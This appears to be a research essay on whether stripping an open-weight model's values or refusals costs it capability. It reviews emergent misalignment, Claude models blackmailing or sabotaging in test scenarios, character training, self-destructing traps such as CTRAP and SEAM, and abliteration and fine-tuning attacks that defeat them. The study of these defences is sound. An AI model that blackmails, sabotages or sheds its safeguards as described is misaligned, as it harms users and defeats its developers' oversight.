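| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as fully as the other model on the first test, but its behaviour elsewhere got much less bad. Soligo and colleagues found that ordinary models seem to learn a general change of character more easily than a narrow bad habit. The trait training may have reversed that. This would protect users against an accidental change of character, but it would do less to stop someone who wanted bad medical advice.

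Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in this comparison. The two versions differ in all of their reinforcement learning, not only the 5% devoted to traits, and extensive reinforcement learning on any subject might make a model's existing behaviour harder to change. The right comparison would be with the copy they used in their other experiments, which had the same amount of training but no trait conversations.

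These results concern how well the model's character persists. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the model on science, mathematics and coding before the harmful fine-tuning but reported no such scores afterwards, so we can't tell whether it lost ability as it lost some of its character. If its GPQA score fell from 76.2% to 71.5%, for example, the model would have lost the improvement that came with its good traits.

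They also tested resistance to prompts. An instruction to act as a careless medical adviser lowered the average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144 in the copy with the usual training, and from 0.455 to 0.336 in the trait-trained copy. An instruction to be a careful adviser helped both about equally. The trait training made the model harder to push towards harm without making it harder to instruct in general, but someone who can edit the weights doesn't need to rely on prompts.

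### Teaching the reasons behind good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of stopping Claude models from blackmail and similar behaviour in test scenarios. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do wrong in similar situations reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values and reasoning reduced it to about 3%. Conversations in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as the best of these with about 1/28 as much text, even though the AI in the test scenarios is acting for itself and not advising anyone.

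The quality of the reasoning mattered most. In the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely. The rate of bad behaviour was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. In further experiments, researchers trained a model in the style of pre-training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, before it learned to chat. A large enough collection of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

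If a model learns its values as reasons, they are closer to reasoning than a refusal habit is. The model practises a kind of planning when it learns to list its options, check who would object and ask whether an instruction is legitimate. But planning a fraud would use the same steps with different standards at the end, so someone might be able to replace the standards and keep the planning.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the effects last. They trained three versions of a small Claude model on constitution documents and a fourth without them, then put all four through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The three trained on the documents stayed ahead. This is evidence that the effects persist through further training, but that training pushed in the same direction as the values. *Teaching Claude Why* reports no test of training that pushes against the values, as stripping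 would, and no ability scores.

Another of their findings suggests that the values may be easier to get past than the persistence results imply. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. After the constitution training, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The trained character seems partly tied to the name Claude, so a model given another name could lose some of its values and keep its abilities, because the change wouldn't affect what it knows.

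### Protection from characters of any kind

Deep character training may also protect a model from emergent misalignment for reasons that have little to do with good values. In *Context Awareness*, researchers took the 11 characters that Maiya and colleagues had trained and fine-tuned each one on corrupted data of the kind that causes such misalignment. They then tested the characters on three sets of questions unrelated to the subject of that data. In Qwen2.5 7B, every character, including the humorous, poetic and mathematical ones, gave critically misaligned answers less often than the ordinary model did after the same fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the characters gave strong protection, but the sarcastic one made the model more susceptible.

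If a fondness for poetry protects a model against becoming malicious, the protection can't come from the content of that particular value. It might come from the training process, since any extra fine-tuning could make a model slower to change. The variety of the examples might also matter, because the method teaches each trait through many different situations and so trains the model to behave consistently across them. Or the content of the character as a whole might matter, if most characters, even frivolous ones, include enough decency to help.

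Three controls would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could run the same process with an empty character, using only statements like "I read the question before I answer". They could give a model the same amount of fine-tuning on varied text unrelated to character. They could also train a model on conventional safety examples with the same amount of computing. If the empty character protected the model as well as the loving character did, the protection would come from the training process rather than the values.

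The protection might also be narrower than it looks. Betley and colleagues found that emergent misalignment is stronger when a question resembles the training data, and the three sets of questions here were chosen to differ from that data. A character-trained model could behave well on those questions and badly on others that look more like the corrupted examples. *Context Awareness* also measured persistence (how far the models' behaviour changed), not whether their abilities changed with it.

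Maiya and colleagues had tested how well the same characters withstood prompts to abandon them. They asked each model to answer 500 requests and added one of eight such prompts, for example an appeal to answer in a way that felt true to its real identity. A classifier then predicted from the answer which of the 11 characters had written it. On average, the trained characters withstood the prompts better than characters created by a standing instruction or by steering.

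They also placed an ordinary answer from the original model at the start of a conversation and asked the trained model to continue. After the first stage of character training, the classifier's accuracy (where 1 is perfect) was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After the second stage, in which the models generated reflections on themselves and conversations with themselves, it was 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. The second stage made the character much more likely to persist after an answer in a different voice.

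None of this involved changing the weights back, which would be easy in these models for anyone who has the original. The character lies in a small correction that LoRA added to the original weights, and removing it restores the original model exactly, with all its abilities. That also brings back the original assistant's habits, including its refusals, so it doesn't produce a model without values. But it shows that a character can persist under every prompt a tester tries and still be removed without any loss of ability.

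### A matched comparison

None of these studies compares how much ability matched models lose when one is stripped of a deeply trained character and the other of a simple refusal habit. Such a test would need two copies of one model, one trained only to refuse and the other trained on character while it learned its skills. Researchers would strip both to the same degree, using the best methods available for each, then give both the same brief retraining to repair damage caused by careless removal.

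Suppose that the refusal-only copy scores 70% before stripping and 69% after, and the character-trained copy scores 74% before and 69% after. The extra loss from stripping the character is then:

(74 − 69) − (70 − 69) = 4 points.

The two stripped models are equally capable, although the character-trained model's larger loss could be taken as evidence that character and ability are connected. Character training had raised its score by 4 points and stripping removed them, so a misuser ends up with a model no less capable than if it had been trained only to refuse. To deter misuse, the stripped copy of the character-trained model would have to score well below 69%.

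## Making the loss of values costly by design

Deep character training may never make a model's abilities depend on its values on its own, but a developer could try to create that dependence before releasing the model. Researchers have built models that work normally until someone fine-tunes them on harmful examples, and then lose most of their general ability. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) calls this strategy self-destruction. It is meant to leave anyone who removes the model's values with a useless model. A more common strategy, which the paper calls anchoring, tries to make the values persist by stopping the model from learning harmful behaviour at all.

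### Rehearsing the attack

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, set such a trap by rehearsing the attack during safety training. They first calculate the gradient on a set of harmful examples, meaning the slope of the loss for every weight, which shows how harmful fine-tuning would change the model. They then work out where one small step of that fine-tuning would leave the weights. Next they check how close this hypothetical model is to collapse, which they define as producing one fixed word, "error", whatever the input. Finally, they adjust the real weights so that the hypothetical model moves closer to collapse while the real one still answers ordinary questions and refuses harmful ones. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

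ordinary loss(θ) + λ × collapse loss(θ − α × g),

where g is the gradient on the harmful examples, α is the size of the rehearsed step, and λ sets how much the trap counts against ordinary behaviour.

Yi and colleagues tested the trap on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. After fine-tuning on harmful examples alone, an ordinary version of Google's Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers to 39.4% of test requests on average, and the trapped version to 5.2%. The trap lowered the rate from 34.2% to 10.4% in Llama 2 7B and from 22.4% to 1.5% in Qwen2 7B. When the researchers asked a trapped model for offensive words after the harmful training, it began a sentence and then repeated "error" hundreds of times. Legitimate fine-tuning still worked. Averaged over the three models, accuracy on school mathematics was 40.7% with or without the trap, and accuracy on two text-sorting tasks changed by less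 than a percentage point. The safety training took 2.8 times as long, but a developer would do it only once.

The trap's effectiveness depended on the size of the rehearsed step. In one set of tests, harmful answers fell to 2.2% with the best step size, but stayed at 12.2% with a step a tenth as large and 10.5% with one ten times as large. Yi and colleagues designed the method for companies that let customers fine-tune a model online, where the company runs the training and can roughly predict it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train them however they like, which makes the training harder to predict.

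### Setting harmful and ordinary training against each other

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, directly measured how much ability a trapped model loses, which counting harmful answers does not show. Their method, SEAM, is designed to make the gradient on harmful examples point in the opposite direction to the gradient on ordinary ones, so that training on harmful examples undoes what the model learned from ordinary ones.

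Suppose a model has two weights, with a gradient of (3, 4) on harmful examples and (−4, −3) on ordinary ones. Harmful fine-tuning moves the weights against the first gradient, say by (−0.3, −0.4). The loss on harmful examples changes by roughly (−0.3 × 3) + (−0.4 × 4) = −2.5, and the loss on ordinary examples by (−0.3 × −4) + (−0.4 × −3) = +2.4. The model gets better at harmful answers and worse at ordinary ones by almost the same amount.

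SEAM minimises a sum of three terms:

loss = unlearning loss + α × refusal loss + β × cos(harmful gradient, ordinary gradient).

The first term falls as the model gets worse at writing harmful answers, so an attacker has to train for longer, which does more damage to the model's general ability. The second falls as the model gets better at refusing. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions; in the example it is −0.96. When Wang and colleagues left out the cosine term, harmful fine-tuning barely affected the model's general ability, so that term produces the loss of general ability.

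They tested five models on four multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, and fine-tuned each one on harmful examples at several strengths. Average accuracy before and after the strongest attack was:

| Model | Ordinary version, before | SEAM version, before | Ordinary version, after | SEAM version, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.6% | 50.8% | 50.2% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60.1% | 59.3% | 53.9% | 25.3% |
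| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.9% | 63.3% | 56.2% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.8% | 51.0% | 48.0% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 55.2% | 57.0% | 26.0% |

The attacked SEAM models scored about as well as guessing on four-option questions, and samples of their writing were strings of "to", "the" and "a". A classifier rated the harmfulness of their answers at 0%, compared with 77% to 80% for the ordinary versions. No experiment on refusal or character described so far has produced such a large and consistent loss of ability, and it happened here because the developers designed the models to lose ability when attacked.

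The trap also lowers scores for people who never attack the model. The loss was 0.8 points in two of the models but 6.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. The best abliterations have lowered the scores of ordinary chat models by about a point, so the trap would reduce that Llama model's scores for every user by more than a careful misuser loses by removing refusals from an untrapped model. The trap interfered less with legitimate fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the SEAM version of Llama 2 scored within 1.5 points of the ordinary one on two text-sorting tasks and school mathematics, and 3.3 points higher on a test of general helpfulness.

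Attacks of intermediate strength sometimes succeeded. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score is above 10% and its average accuracy is above 30%. None of their main attacks on Llama 2 compromised the model, but in their extra tests, one attack left Llama 3.1 8B at 12.6% harmfulness and 35.5% accuracy, and another left Llama 3.2 3B at 17.5% and 40.4%. The ordinary versions of these two models reached at least 77% harmfulness under the same attacks.

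The collapse in the two-weight example is also avoidable. Raising the first weight by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 reduces both losses by about 0.1, though progress is much slower. Only exactly opposed gradients would rule out such a step, and a real model has billions of weights to adjust. Wang and colleagues tried to find such steps on Llama 2 by also rewarding ordinary ability during the harmful fine-tuning. This attempt, the simplest one, failed, with harmfulness staying below 10% and accuracy between 42% and 45%.

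### Good answers to the wrong question

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler approach in *SDD* that needs no gradients from a simulated attack. They trained Llama 2 7B to respond to harmful requests with well-written answers to unrelated questions. For example, a request for help with bullying might get a short biography of a novelist. Harmful fine-tuning makes the model's previous answers less likely. Since those answers are well written, they expected the model's general ability to fall too.

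The chat version scored 47.0% on MMLU with this training and 29.3% after further fine-tuning on harmful examples. On OpenBookQA, a test of school science, it fell from 33.0% to 13.8%. Harmless fine-tuning raised both scores by about 2 points. But Chen and colleagues give no matching scores for an unprotected model after the same harmful fine-tuning, so the defence may not have caused all of the fall. The OpenBookQA score is also well below the 25% that guessing would give on a four-option test. The model may have stopped giving answers in the expected form, which is easier to repair than lost knowledge.

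The method also changes what ordinary users see, because a protected model responds to a harmful request with something irrelevant. Chen and colleagues made a second version that refuses before giving the irrelevant answer. They acknowledge that a person would simply decline.

### Linking one trait to another

A developer could also directly link the loss of good character to incompetence. The closest thing to a test so far is a small 2026 experiment in which a researcher linked misalignment to a love of owls.

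The researcher first trained a small LoRA adapter on bad financial advice, which made Qwen2.5 7B broadly misaligned. The researcher then froze the adapter and trained the model's own weights, alternately teaching the model to love owls with the adapter attached and to answer normally with it detached. After the researcher discarded the adapter, the model behaved normally until something pushed it back into a similar misaligned state.

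When the researcher trained the model on bad financial advice again, it named the owl as its favourite animal 91.7% of the time. After training on two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment, neither of which was used to build the link, it did so 64.2% and 74.2% of the time. The owl preference was therefore linked at least partly to a general bad character rather than to the subject of finance.

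The trait in this experiment was a liking for owls, not incompetence, and the researcher did not measure any loss of ability. Incompetence would probably be harder to install in a lasting way. Training on bad financial advice doesn't teach a model to stop liking owls, so the harmful training left the link intact. But someone who wanted a capable model for harmful work would train it on correct chemistry or working code, which would work directly against an installed incompetence.

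A second difficulty is what triggers the loss of capability. If the trigger is a malicious character, a model that has lost only its refusals might never lose capability, because such models don't become broadly malicious. Many misusers only want the refusals removed.

The researcher also used the method in reverse, to weaken the links behind emergent misalignment. In each of five rounds, a new correction made the model give bad medical advice, and the researcher trained the weights underneath to behave like the original model on everything outside medicine. Bad medical training then produced broad misalignment in 11% of answers instead of 26%. The rate also fell from 50.9% to 26% after bad financial training and from 21.5% to 8.9% after bad sports training, though neither subject was used in the five rounds. The models still gave bad advice about 90% of the time within finance and sport.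 The method would therefore help a company that corrupted its model by accident, but would not stop anyone who wanted the bad advice.

### Defences that only protect refusals

Most defences aim only to keep refusals in place. Young lists several, including one that trains a model to refuse even when its refusal direction is missing. On Llama 3 8B, it cut the success rate of attacks that remove that direction from 53% to 10%. Another plants misleading directions so that attackers find those instead of the real one, and it reduced the success rate of one weight-editing attack from 88.7% to 18%. These figures measure how well refusals survive attacks, not whether a model that loses them becomes less capable.

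Protection against one kind of removal often fails against another. Young cites a test in which defences designed to resist fine-tuning still let abliteration succeed 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 99% for an undefended model. SEAM has the same weakness because its trap responds to harmful fine-tuning, which abliteration doesn't involve. When Wang and colleagues abliterated their protected Llama 2, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 99% without protection. Also training the model on more varied refusals lowered the rate to 36%. Wang and colleagues did not report capability scores for the abliterated model.

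In *Fool's Gold* (2026), Young describes a different kind of defence, which makes most of a model's answers to hazardous requests false once its refusals have been removed. It damages only the ability a misuser wants, so ordinary users should lose little, and a plausible wrong answer may waste more of a misuser's time than gibberish would. But a toxicologist or security tester who removed the refusals for a good reason would get the same false answers, and might act on them.

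### When outsiders run the test

Defences tend to look much weaker when someone other than their inventors tests them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues which found that inventors often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Outside testers put the best achieved so far at several hundred steps. This gap need not mean the inventors were careless, since Zloczower and colleagues describe earlier work in which changing details as small as the random seed overturned the published conclusions about two well-known defences.

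Hossain and colleagues tried nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences, with 40 variations of each attack on each model. They accepted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its MMLU-Pro score, so a model that started at 50% could fall no lower than 45%. For every model, at least one accepted attack produced answers that scored above 0.74 out of 1 for harmfulness.

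Zloczower and colleagues varied only how long the attacker trains. A developer has to build a defence once, before release, whereas an attacker can look at the weights and then decide how much effort to put in. Their paper cites older advice from computer security that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. They applied six defences, including CTRAP and SDD, to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then prolonged the same harmful fine-tuning and measured harmfulness and ability along the way.

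In all 72 runs, the defended model ended more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on the 0-to-1 scale. Under the strongest setting on Llama 3.1 8B, the six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one in harmfulness. The defences still had some value. One kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several other runs harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, as intended for a self-destructing model. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that the defences delay harmful fine-tuning more often than they prevent it.

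They did not test SEAM, the defence that caused the most dramatic collapse. But according to *Fool's Gold*, other researchers have since broken it with attacks that preserve the model's capability. Wang and colleagues had named such attacks as a gap in their work.

A defence can also look strong because of how the developer stores the weights. Suppose a model uses a weight w, and the developer stores it as v, where w = 0.1 × v. The model's answers don't change, but each training step moves w 100 times less than before, because the slope of the loss with respect to v is a tenth of the slope with respect to w, and a change in v changes w by only a tenth as much. The model seems to resist retraining, although it still has all its knowledge.

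Earlier research had suggested that a model resists harmful fine-tuning if its developer filters dangerous material out of the pre-training text. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that researchers easily reproduced that resistance in an unfiltered model by changing how its weights were expressed. They suggest that the filtering may have had little or no protective effect of its own. The same doubt applies to any trap whose inventors judge it by how slowly an attack succeeds.

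### Can the damage be undone?

Further training can restore some lost abilities, as it did in the unlearned models of Xu and colleagues, but it may not repair a full collapse. Wang and colleagues tried to restore a collapsed Llama 2 using about 50 times as much computing as the attack. Its average accuracy rose from 24.5% to at most 25.8%, compared with 51.6% for the original model. They suggest that a full repair might take about as much computing as training a model from scratch.

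A misuser has little reason to repair a collapsed model, because the original download still works. They can delete the broken copy and try another method, as often as their computing budget allows. A failed attempt wastes little more than the computing it used, and the trap has to hold against every attempt. Even a successful trap falls short of full entanglement, because it makes only particular methods of stripping the model's values destructive.

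### How large a loss would deter anyone

Suppose that a trap did hold, and that the best stripped version of a model was noticeably worse than the original. One way to judge the size of the loss is to ask how long it takes AI developers to make that much progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, and in a September 2026 data insight it put the rise in the best score at about 14 points a year since September 2024. A loss on the index then converts to

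months of progress = 12 × points lost / 14.

A loss of 2 index points sets a misuser back by less than two months, a loss of 7 by six months, and a loss of 14 by a year. A drop of 7 percentage points on MMLU is not necessarily a drop of 7 points on the index, so a tester would have to run the stripped model on the index's own benchmarks to use this formula. The rate describes the best models from any developer, and open-weight models may improve faster or slower.

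Even so, the conversion suggests that modest losses would deter few people. Hossain and colleagues note that the leading open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only several months. A misuser who uses open-weight models already accepts that delay, and if stripping a model's values sets them back another two months, they can wait for the next release.

An average is also the wrong measure for someone planning a particular crime, who needs only one skill. One of Young's edits, for example, damaged a model's coding far more than its average score, a loss that would matter to someone who wanted malware but not to someone who wanted help with a poison. A trap could also ruin a model's general knowledge but leave the useful skill largely intact, or damaged in a way that a little specialised training could fix. Wang and colleagues tried to restore general ability, which is a much bigger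 job than restoring one skill.

The misuser can also choose another model. On the one skill that matters, let o be the score the misuser would get from a model with no trap, s the best score they can get from the same model with a trap, and b the best score from any other model they could strip. The trap then lowers what they can achieve by

o − (the larger of s and b).

If the trapped model scores 80% with its values intact (o) and 25% without them (s), and the best untrapped model scores 76% (b), the trapped model has lost 55 points. The misuser has lost only 4, because they switch to the other model. One developer's trap can take away no more than that developer's lead over the best untrapped alternative. On Epoch's index, even a perfect trap in an open model 3 points ahead of its nearest untrapped rival could set misusers back by only about two and a half months.

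The loss would become large only if every developer of a comparable open-weight model used a working trap. Even then, b could not fall below the level of the models people have already downloaded, because developers can't add traps to those.
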